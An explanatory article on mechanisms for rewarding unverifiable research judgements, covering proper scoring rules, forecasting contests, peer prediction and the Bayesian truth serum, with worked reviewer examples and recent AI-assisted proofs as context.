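# Peer prediction, proper scoring and replication markets as rewards for unverifiable research

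## Why research is hard to reward when it is done

Peer prediction, proper scoring rules and replication markets pay people for judgements about research that nobody can yet verify. A proper scoring rule pays for a stated probability once the outcome is known, and people earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Peer prediction pays for a person's answer without using the outcome, based on how well that answer predicts, or agrees with, someone else's. In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay out if a finding holds up when another team tests it on new data.

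Such mechanisms are needed because universities, funders and journals award posts, grants and journal space within a few years of a piece of research, which is usually too early to know whether it is right, let alone whether it matters. So they ask other researchers for their opinions, and seldom find out later whether those opinions were careful.

Here, a claim is one specific, testable statement from a piece of research, for example that people who have slept badly take larger gambles. The ground truth is what an ideal check of the claim would reveal. The contribution is the research itself, whether a result, a method or an idea. A report is the judgement, review or probability that a participant gives the mechanism about the research.

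### How soon anyone can tell

Mathematics comes closest to research that others can check on delivery. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. No referee could have read the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms. One day later the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof after running it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann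 Hypothesis* (2026).

The prize money takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute will consider an award only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted it.

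Some of that caution is still justified, because a kernel checks the proof of whatever statement the code contains, and someone has to confirm that it is the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, since Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same post examines 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, the certifiers did check that the statement was right, by comparing Alpöge's statement with the definition already in Mathlib.

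How much a theorem matters is another separate judgement, which specialists make from experience and a proof checker cannot provide. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) called the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős "cool", but wrote of newer OpenAI results closer to his own work, "I feel their importance in my bones".

Empirical claims are much harder to check. To find out whether bad sleep leads to larger gambles, another team has to recruit new people and run the study again, usually with a bigger sample. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this on a large scale for SCORE, a research credibility program funded by the US defence agency DARPA. They drew claims from 3,900 papers and made 1,500 of those papers eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164,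 about one eligible paper in nine. Time and cost were the main factors in which papers got tested. The median sample size was 545 in the replications and 206 in the originals. The papers dated from 2009 to 2018 and the results came out in April 2026, so even the newest papers were more than seven years old by then, which is longer than hiring and promotion committees wait.

Even after the wait, a replication does not settle with certainty whether a claim is true. It can fail by chance, because the new team made a mistake, or because the setting differed in a way that nobody recognised as important. It can also succeed when the claim is wrong, if both studies share the same faulty measure. Teams also have to decide what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A replication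 today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) tested the usual statistical criteria for success in a numerical study tailored to the SCORE data, and found that at typical sample sizes one original study and one replication often hold too little information for a definite conclusion. A payment can depend only on the result of an actual test, and that result is noisy evidence of whether the claim is true.

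Cheaper checks than replication exist, and they answer different questions. Researchers have long used the names for them loosely; the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out definitions that the center, a US non-profit, adopted for SCORE:

- Reproduction asks the same question with the same data and the same analysis. For the sleep study, someone runs the authors' own analysis on the authors' own data file and sees whether the same numbers come out.
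- Robustness work keeps the question and the data but tries other justifiable analyses, say a different rule for excluding people who misunderstood the gamble.
- Replication puts the same question to independent data. These may be newly collected, or they may already exist, provided the original study did not use them.

A claim can pass one check and fail another. A reproduction would reveal an arithmetic error but not a fluke in the original sample, because it reuses the same data. Reproduction should be the easy check, but it requires the data, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for 24% of a sample of 600 papers.

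With some ideas, we would like to pay for what other people later do with them more than for their correctness. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed techniques for putting Yang-Mills theory on a rigorous mathematical footing. (Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces.) In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that the theory is mathematically consistent, and the proof builds on Balaban's techniques, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If Witten is right, the value of the work stayed hidden for decades largely because so few people took it up, and a reviewer could hardly have predicted that from the papers. Witten also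 doubts that the new proof will change how physicists work, so the value of Balaban's idea is arguably still open.

Judging research takes time from people who have little to spare. Annual publications rose from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, and the Center for Open Science notes that the pool of reviewers has not kept pace. AI widens the gap. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI pushes the cost of a new hypothesis towards zero while the cost of a physical test stays roughly the same. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions to the preprint server arXiv in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier.

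### Two reviewers and one paper

For example, two reviewers read the same paper, whose main claim is either sound or unsound. Before reading, both think the claim is sound with probability 0.6, which is their prior. Each then forms a favourable or unfavourable impression. This impression is the reviewer's signal, which is what a participant privately observes about a claim before reporting. The impression is favourable with probability 0.8 if the claim is sound and 0.3 if it is unsound.

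A reviewer with a favourable impression should now think better of the paper. The revised probability is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it as the share of favourable impressions that come from sound papers:

P(sound | favourable) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8

P(sound | unfavourable) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3

The signal also carries news about the other reviewer. Assume that the two impressions are independent once the paper's soundness is given, so that neither reviewer has talked to the other and no shared prejudice sways both. A reviewer with a favourable impression then expects the colleague to have one too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. After an unfavourable impression the figure drops to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Someone who could see both impressions would find this:

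| Impressions | How often this happens | Probability that the paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Both unfavourable | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Two honest reviewers who agree tell an editor much more than one reviewer does. If they disagree, the editor's probability ends up slightly below the 0.6 that everyone started with.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers begin with the same three numbers (0.6, 0.8 and 0.3) and that each knows the other does. Theorists call this a common prior. This is a strong assumption, because real reviewers disagree about how often papers in their field are sound and how easily an unsound one can impress them.

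### What the payment is for

A journal that pays these reviewers could be trying to buy an honest report, an accurate forecast of a test's result, or a better supply of papers. A payment rule that works for one of these may do nothing for the others.

The journal wants each reviewer to report their actual impression, which it cannot observe. One crude rule pays each reviewer 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a favourable impression expects 0.70 from reporting "favourable" and 0.30 from reporting the opposite. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression expects 0.55 from reporting honestly and 0.45 from lying. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither reviewer can gain by changing strategy alone.

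The same rule has other equilibria. Under honest reporting, the two reviewers match with probability 0.42 + 0.22 = 0.64, so each earns 0.64 on average. If both say "favourable" about every paper, whatever they thought of it, they always match and each earns 1, and a reviewer who switches to "unfavourable" earns nothing. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports no longer depend on what the reviewers observed. It also pays more than honest reporting and doesn't require them to read the paper.

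A forecast can be judged against a firmer standard, the actual outcome. The journal asks for the probability that a replication will succeed, waits for the replication, and pays according to how close the forecast came. Settlement is the moment when the outcome is fixed and the money is paid. The Center for Open Science has run a similar contest, in which teams gave each of a set of claims a score between 0 and 1 for its chance of replicating. The prize for winning the third round was 7,500 dollars.

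The right forecast of a replication's result generally differs from the right belief about the claim. Suppose a replication succeeds nine times in ten when the claim is sound and one time in ten when it is not. The reviewer with a favourable impression believes the paper is sound with probability 0.8, but should forecast success with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Someone who pays for forecasts therefore gets predictions of the replication's result, which reflect any flaws in the replication.

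Neither payment depends on how much the paper contributes. The reviewers could report 0.8 for a paper that opens up a new field or for one that measures something nobody needed to know, and even a perfect mechanism for eliciting that report would treat the two alike. The payments also go to the reviewers, and the authors get nothing unless the journal adds a rule that turns reports into rewards.

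Most of the theory concerns honest reports and forecasts, probably because a report can be compared with another person's report and a forecast with an outcome. There is nothing to compare a contribution with until someone turns its value into a question with an answer. Tomašev and colleagues, who want contributions priced in an economy of human and AI researchers, concede that impact can't always be estimated reliably in advance. In 1990, forecasters could reasonably have been asked whether anyone would ever complete a proof with Balaban's techniques, but they would have waited 36 years to be paid.

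## Proper scoring rules: paying for a probability once the outcome is known

Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would issue whichever forecast they expected to score best, even if it differed from what they believed about the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for probabilities that removes this incentive.

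Let x be 1 if the event happens, say a successful replication, and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the probability that the forecaster states. The Brier score in its modern form is

Brier score = (q − x)²

and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the same squared error for the event not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice as large.) The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. To turn a Brier score into money, a journal can pay M × (1 − (q − x)²), where M is the most it will ever pay for one forecast.

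### Why the honest report is the best one

Suppose a forecaster believes that a replication will succeed with probability p, and reports q. Success costs them (1 − q)² and failure costs them q², so

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report appears only in the squared term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

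Here are the expected losses for a forecaster who believes 0.7, with the absolute error |q − x| for comparison:

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1 unless p is exactly a half. A journal that paid by absolute error would therefore receive only forecasts of 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, by contrast, Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

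Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster can lose an unlimited amount on one confident mistake. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that a sponsor who uses an unbounded score can't guarantee that forecasters will never owe money.

There are infinitely many other proper rules, and the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 how to build them. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. Take any curve G(p) that bends upwards, and let it be the expected reward of an honest forecaster with belief p. For a report q, draw the tangent to the curve at q and pay its height at the two ends:

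reward if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
reward if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q)

Someone who believes p and reports q expects a score equal to the height of that tangent at p. Because the curve bends upwards, the tangent lies below it everywhere except at q, so the expected score is highest when q = p. Setting G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) gives one minus the Brier score.

Proper rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 0.7 and two people report 0.9 and 0.51. On average, the report of 0.51 does better under the Brier score, while 0.9 does better under the spherical score, which is also proper.

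All of this assumes that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. An author who could spoil the replication might earn more by forecasting failure and then causing it.

### What a Brier score of 0.25 means

A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every claim, because the squared error is the same whether the replication succeeds or fails. Anyone can get this score without reading the papers, and a forecaster who knows something about the claims can still do no better.

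The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed why in 1973, by splitting the average Brier score into parts. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and let b be the share of all claims that replicate. In the terms that Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use,

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

- Uncertainty is b(1 − b). It depends only on the claims and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them replicate.
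- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of that group that replicated.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and b. It is zero for someone who gives every claim the same probability.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same parts more briefly. It replaces each stated probability with the share of its group that replicated. The resulting improvement in the score is the miscalibration, and the new probabilities' advantage over always saying b is the discrimination.

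Suppose 50 claims out of 100 replicate. A forecaster gives 0.9 to 50 claims, of which 35 replicate, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 15 replicate. Uncertainty is 0.25. Miscalibration is 0.04, since the true shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and discrimination is also 0.04. Miscalibration is added to uncertainty and discrimination is subtracted, so the score is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 each time. If the forecaster had given the same two groups 0.7 and 0.3, the score would have been 0.21.

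Something like this probably happened in the Center for Open Science's contest to predict replications. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results* reports that every team did better than randomly drawn scores but worse than a constant score of 0.5. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, gives a median ROC-AUC of 0.53 for the first round. ROC-AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher score than one that failed, and guessing gives 0.5. With so little discrimination, even modest overconfidence was enough to do worse than the constant.

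A score of 0.25 is also easier to achieve when the replication rate is far from a half. In Brier's example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. Saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21 in the modern form, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.1. Raw scores from different sets of claims are therefore hard to compare. Expressing each score as a proportional improvement over a baseline forecast's score would adjust for this, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting ratio is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is.

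### Paying enough for someone to read the paper

Under a proper scoring rule, a reviewer does best by reporting what they believe, even if they formed that belief without opening the paper. For the reviewer in the previous section, the right forecast of a successful replication is 0.58 before reading. A favourable impression, which comes 60% of the time, raises it to 0.74, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.34.

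Reading lowers the expected Brier score from 0.2436 to 0.2052. The gain of 0.0384 is the average squared distance between the forecasts after reading and the forecast before it, and it has to cover the cost c of reading:

c < M × average of (forecast after reading − forecast before reading)²

If careful reading takes 200 dollars' worth of the reviewer's time, M must be at least 5,208 dollars. The reviewer then earns 4,140 dollars on average, while a colleague who skips the paper and writes 0.58 earns 3,940, so nearly all the money pays for information the journal already had. Noise in the replication raises the required M. If the journal could observe the ground truth directly, the gain from reading would be 0.06 and M could fall to 3,333 dollars.

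The journal could instead pay reviewers only for improving on the forecast of 0.58. Market scoring rules, which run some prediction markets, apply the same idea to each trade. Paying this way would lower the average payment to a reviewer who reads the paper to 200 dollars. But a reviewer who says 0.74 and then sees the replication fail would owe the journal 1,100 dollars, and few people would review on those terms.

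In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the rule that rewards effort most when payments must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. The best rule in their setting amounts to a choice between two bets that are worth the same to someone who hasn't done the work. For this reviewer, the bets could be 875 dollars if the replication succeeds or 1,208 dollars if it fails. A reviewer who doesn't read expects 507.50 dollars from either bet. One who reads can choose the bet that fits their impression and expects 707.50 dollars, and the extra 200 dollars just covers the effort. The largest possible payment is less than a quarter of what the Brier score needs.

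In exchange for the saving, the journal learns only whether the reviewer's forecast is above or below 0.58. Liu and Saona (2026) give a similar example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, with a prior of 0.5, where reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all earn the same. The journal also has to know the right prior before it can set the bets. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule, as economists call the Brier score, can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule when the sponsor understands the setting well. But Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, find that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal under certain kinds of ignorance about what reviewers can find out.

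Reviews usually cover several questions, and averaging the scores can badly weaken the incentive. Li and colleagues encountered this problem in peer grading. Suppose a form has ten questions and careful reading typically settles only one, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which. Averaging the ten scores then cuts the reward for settling that question to roughly a tenth of what it would be if only that question counted. Their remedy is to let the reviewer choose, after reading, the one question that will count.

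These calculations also assume that the reviewer cares only about the average payment. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes an event has a 0.75 probability and can earn a Brier payment of up to 100. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the event happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, so the analyst expects 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that. One fix is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a score worth 93.75 becomes a 93.75% chance of the prize. This works because people prefer a bigger chance of winning to a smaller one, whatever their attitude to risk.

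### When only the best forecasters win

Few sponsors pay every forecaster by score. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers rank the teams by Brier score and give money only to the top three. In such a contest, an honest forecast may not give a team the best chance of beating the others.

Witkowski and colleagues show this with two forecasters who believe that an event will happen with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 0.95 instead would raise that chance to 80%, because they would then win whenever the event happens. Real contestants also think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, said afterwards that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well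 as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The replication contest makes gambling even less risky, since each team may enter up to three sets of forecasts and only its best set counts. A team could submit its honest forecasts along with one set that is too optimistic about every claim and another that is too pessimistic.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honest forecasting is not always the best way to win a competition, even over many events. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, while the rivals know nothing and report 0.5. With 32 or more events, the expert is more likely to win by reporting 0.7 and 0.3 than by staying close to the true probabilities. The milder forecasts have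 a worse expected score, but they reduce the effect of luck, and a forecaster with a big lead mainly needs to avoid an unlucky result. Weak forecasters have the opposite incentive and exaggerate. The paper also finds near-honesty between two contestants when each has a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts well, which may describe some contests with few events.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner from the forecasts and outcomes, without any element of chance, can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. There are only as many possible winners as contestants, but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some dishonest reports must do exactly as well as the honest one.

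Their own solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, and each score equal to one minus the Brier score,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so they can raise this chance of winning only by raising their own expected score. Under a proper rule, honest reporting maximizes that score. In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 now expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and a 49.4% chance by reporting 0.95.

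The lottery's weakness, as those figures also show, is that skill hardly matters. Even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning, or one in five among ten teams. With many claims, the sponsor can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the outcomes are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of claims grows. Honesty similarly requires that what a forecaster learns about one claim not change their view of another. Claims that rest on the same questionable measure would break both conditions.

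Another option is to share out a fixed pot. The human entrants in the latest Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, split 5,000 dollars in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This removes most of the reason to gamble on first place, but it isn't quite proper either. When an unlikely outcome occurs, most people score badly and each point is worth a larger share, so forecasters gain by shading their forecasts towards the unlikely side. Over a season of many questions the effect is probably small, since no single outcome moves the total much.

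## Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum: paying for answers to a single question

A journal can't score its reviewers' forecasts against an outcome if nobody will test the claim, or if the test will come too late to matter. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed using another reviewer's report as the outcome. In this method, the original form of peer prediction, reviewers report only their impressions, and the journal works out the forecast that each impression implies.

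### How one review becomes a forecast of another

Take the two reviewers from the earlier example, who each think a paper is sound with probability 0.6 before reading it. The journal pays the first reviewer as follows:

1. Both reviewers privately report "favourable" or "unfavourable".
2. The journal applies Bayes' rule to the first reviewer's report to get the probability that the second reviewer's report is favourable. This is 0.70 after a favourable report and 0.45 after an unfavourable one.
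3. The journal scores that probability against the second reviewer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

It then pays the second reviewer in the same way, with the roles swapped.

If the colleague is honest, a reviewer who truthfully reports a favourable impression expects a Brier score of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. If the reviewer lies, the journal scores a forecast of 0.45 instead, which adds (0.70 − 0.45)² = 0.0625 to the expected loss. A reviewer who truthfully reports an unfavourable impression expects a score of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, and lying again adds 0.0625. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium.

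Paying for simple agreement also makes honesty an equilibrium in this example, but only because of the particular numbers used. Miller and colleagues give a case where it doesn't. Half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54, so a buyer paid for agreement would hide the bad experience. Under peer prediction with the logarithmic score, the same buyer expects to lose 0.69 by being honest and 0.75 by lying.

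Multiplying every payment by the same number makes effort more worthwhile, and adding or subtracting a constant leaves the incentives alone. Suppose again that reading the paper carefully takes 200 dollars' worth of time, and that the journal pays M × (1 − Brier score). Someone who hasn't read the paper does best by reporting "favourable" and expects a score of 0.25, while an honest reader expects 0.225. M must then be at least 8,000 dollars, compared with 5,208 dollars for forecasting a replication, because a colleague's impression is a noisier check. After subtracting 4,080 dollars from every payment, so that the lowest is zero, the journal pays:

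| Own report | Colleague reports "favourable" | Colleague reports "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | $3,200 | $0 |
| Unfavourable | $1,500 | $2,300 |

An honest reader earns 2,120 dollars on average if the colleague is also honest. A reviewer who says "favourable" without reading earns 1,920 with an honest colleague, but if both reviewers do this, they earn 3,200 each.

With three or more reviewers, the journal can recover most of this money. In Miller and colleagues' scheme, it charges each reviewer the amount earned by another reviewer whose payment the first can't influence. The charges cancel out the payments, honest reviewers break even on average, and the journal only has to add a flat fee of 200 dollars for their time. An unlucky reviewer could still owe 3,000 dollars after receiving the fee.

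When reviews arrive one at a time, the journal can score each review against the next one, but the last reviewer has nobody to predict and so no reason to be honest. The previous reviewer then can't count on being scored against an honest review, and the incentive to be honest fails for each earlier reviewer in turn, back to the first. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last three reviews secret until all are in, then scoring them in a ring, with each reviewer predicting the next and the last predicting the first.

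### What the journal has to know

To calculate 0.70 and 0.45, the journal needs to know how often papers are sound and how often sound and unsound papers make a good impression. The reviewers must also agree with its figures. Under the payments above, a reviewer does best by reporting "favourable" whenever they think the colleague's probability of doing so is above 0.575, halfway between the two forecasts.

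A more sceptical reviewer might think that only 30% of papers in the field are sound. After forming a favourable impression of a paper, this reviewer sees a 0.57 probability that the colleague's impression is also favourable, which is just below the threshold. The reviewer therefore expects a slightly higher reward for reporting "unfavourable", despite having liked the paper.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes point out in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that past ratings can reveal the right prior only if people rated honestly before anyone paid them to, in which case the journal doesn't need the mechanism.

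A reviewer may also know something about the colleague that the journal hasn't asked about. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who can guess how computer scientists will see a proposal, and who may report that guess instead of their own opinion. They propose asking for a separate judgement from the perspective of each discipline, so that the economist can report both.

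Reviewers can have outside interests too. A lie costs 500 dollars on average under the payments above, so a reviewer who gains more than that from a rival's rejection will still lie. The journal can raise M to outweigh such interests, if it can guess how large they are.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Under his Bayesian truth serum (BTS), each participant answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of participants will choose each answer. A participant who chooses answer k receives

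score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

where

- x_k is the share of participants who choose answer k;
- y_k is the geometric mean of the shares that participants predicted for answer k (for n participants, the nth root of the product of their predictions);
- p_j is the share that this participant predicted for answer j;
- Σ_j means adding up over all the possible answers j;
- α is a positive number, set by the organiser, that determines how much the predictions count.

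Suppose 40% of participants say a study will replicate, and the geometric means of their predictions are 25% for "will replicate" and 75% for "won't replicate". The answer "will replicate" earns ln(0.40/0.25) = ln(1.6) = 0.47, and "won't replicate" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = ln(0.8) = −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than participants predicted.

The rest of the formula rewards accurate predictions with a logarithmic score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If α is 1, someone who predicted 25% and 75% loses 0.05, so their total is 0.42 or −0.28, depending on their answer. When α is 1, all participants' total scores add up to zero.

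*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains why this rewards honesty with the example of asking people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Those who have think exaggerating is more common than those who haven't do, and each group knows that the other's estimates differ from its own. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the average prediction of "yes" answers to be too low, and "yes" to be surprisingly common. Someone who hasn't exaggerated expects the same of "no".

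The two-reviewer example shows this in numbers if a thousand people review the paper instead of two. Reviewers with a favourable impression predict that 70% of the reports will be favourable, and the others predict 45%. If everyone is honest, the results are about as follows:

| The paper is | Actual share favourable | Geometric mean of predictions | Score for "favourable" | Score for "unfavourable" |
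|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.53 |
| Unsound | 30% | 51% | −0.54 | 0.42 |

A reviewer with a favourable impression thinks the paper is sound with probability 0.8, so they expect 0.07 from honesty and −0.34 from lying. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression expects 0.14 and −0.31. Honesty is again an equilibrium, and the organiser didn't need to know any of the underlying probabilities.

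BTS relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, and psychologists have often found that they do. In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would wear a "Repent" sign around campus. Those who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than those who refused. Psychologists at first called this a bias, the false consensus effect, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it is reasonable to learn from a sample of one.

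The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a group so large that one person's answer hardly changes the share of people giving each answer. In a panel of three, changing one answer moves the actual share by a third, so people can partly make their own answer more common than predicted, which is what they are paid for.

BTS doesn't require the organiser to know the prior, but the proof also needs participants to share one, so that their predictions differ only because of what they observed. If the thousand others share the original prior, the sceptic who thinks 30% of papers are sound would still do better by lying about a favourable impression (−0.08) than by reporting it honestly (−0.13). Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that predictions vary considerably even among people who give the same answer.

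### Small panels and private priors

Most papers have only two or three reviewers. Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust BTS that works with as few as three people, for questions with two possible answers. Three reviewers, A, B and C, each report an impression and the probability that another reviewer's impression is favourable.

To score A's impression, the journal starts with B's forecast and raises it if A reported "favourable", or lowers it by the same amount if A reported "unfavourable". The amount is the largest that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. If B forecast 0.70, the amount is 0.30, so the result is 1 or 0.40. The journal then scores this "shadow" forecast against C's reported impression, using the Brier score. It scores A's own forecast separately.

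Under the Brier score, a person expects the better score from whichever of two forecasts is closer to their real belief. The two shadow forecasts are equally far from B's forecast, so A wants the higher one whenever A's and B's impressions together justify a higher probability than B forecast. If both impressions are favourable, C's will be favourable with probability 0.76, which is above B's forecast of 0.70. If A's is favourable and B's isn't, the probability is 0.57, which is above B's forecast of 0.45. A should therefore report "favourable" whichever impression B had. The reverse holds if A's impression is unfavourable. B's forecast is the right starting point only if A and B share a prior.

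In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop that assumption by asking each reviewer for two forecasts. After seeing the title and abstract, a reviewer gives the probability that another reviewer will like the paper. After reading the whole paper, they give a new probability. The journal infers the reviewer's impression from whether the probability rose or fell, and scores both forecasts against the other reviewer's impression, which it infers in the same way. The sceptic would start at 0.45 and move up to 0.57 after a favourable impression. The journal would correctly count this as favourable, even though 0.57 is lower than the 0.60 at which the other reviewers start.

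This approach handles only two kinds of impression, and the journal has to collect the first forecast before anyone reads the paper. It is also expensive, because for the original reviewers, reading lowers the expected Brier score of the second forecast by only 0.015, so M would have to be $13,333 to cover $200 worth of work.

Witkowski and Parkes also have a version in which reviewers simply report their impression after reading. This question is easier, but the journal needs to know a minimum amount by which a favourable impression raises every reviewer's forecast compared with an unfavourable one.

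### What happens when people are told that honesty pays

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms and finds little evidence, most of it weak, that any of them makes reports more accurate. Many of the experiments use BTS, and in most of these the experimenters tell participants that honest answers will earn more, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it could work even if the experimenters never calculated a score.

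Weaver and Prelec's main experiments are of this type. In one, 133 people looked at 72 names and terms, such as authors and scientific concepts, and marked the ones they recognised. The experimenters had made up 24 of the 72, so claiming to recognise those was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. In the BTS group, the top-scoring third won 25 dollars each. The experimenters told this group that the method rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had published it in *Science*. In the control group, a random third won 25 dollars each, and the experimenters simply asked for honest answers. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

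The BTS group claimed fewer of the made-up items and about as many of the real ones. The difference was larger when people also earned money for claiming items. BTS participants took 7 minutes 23 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds in the control group, so they were probably more careful as well as more honest.

People also tend to exaggerate their generosity when no money is at stake. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but a group facing a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%. With BTS, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. BTS had a smaller effect in an experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann also reviews. When students voted on whether to fund a public good, 40% voted yes if the donation was real and 81% if it was hypothetical. BTS lowered the hypothetical figure only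 to 66%, and warning students about the bias beforehand worked just as well.

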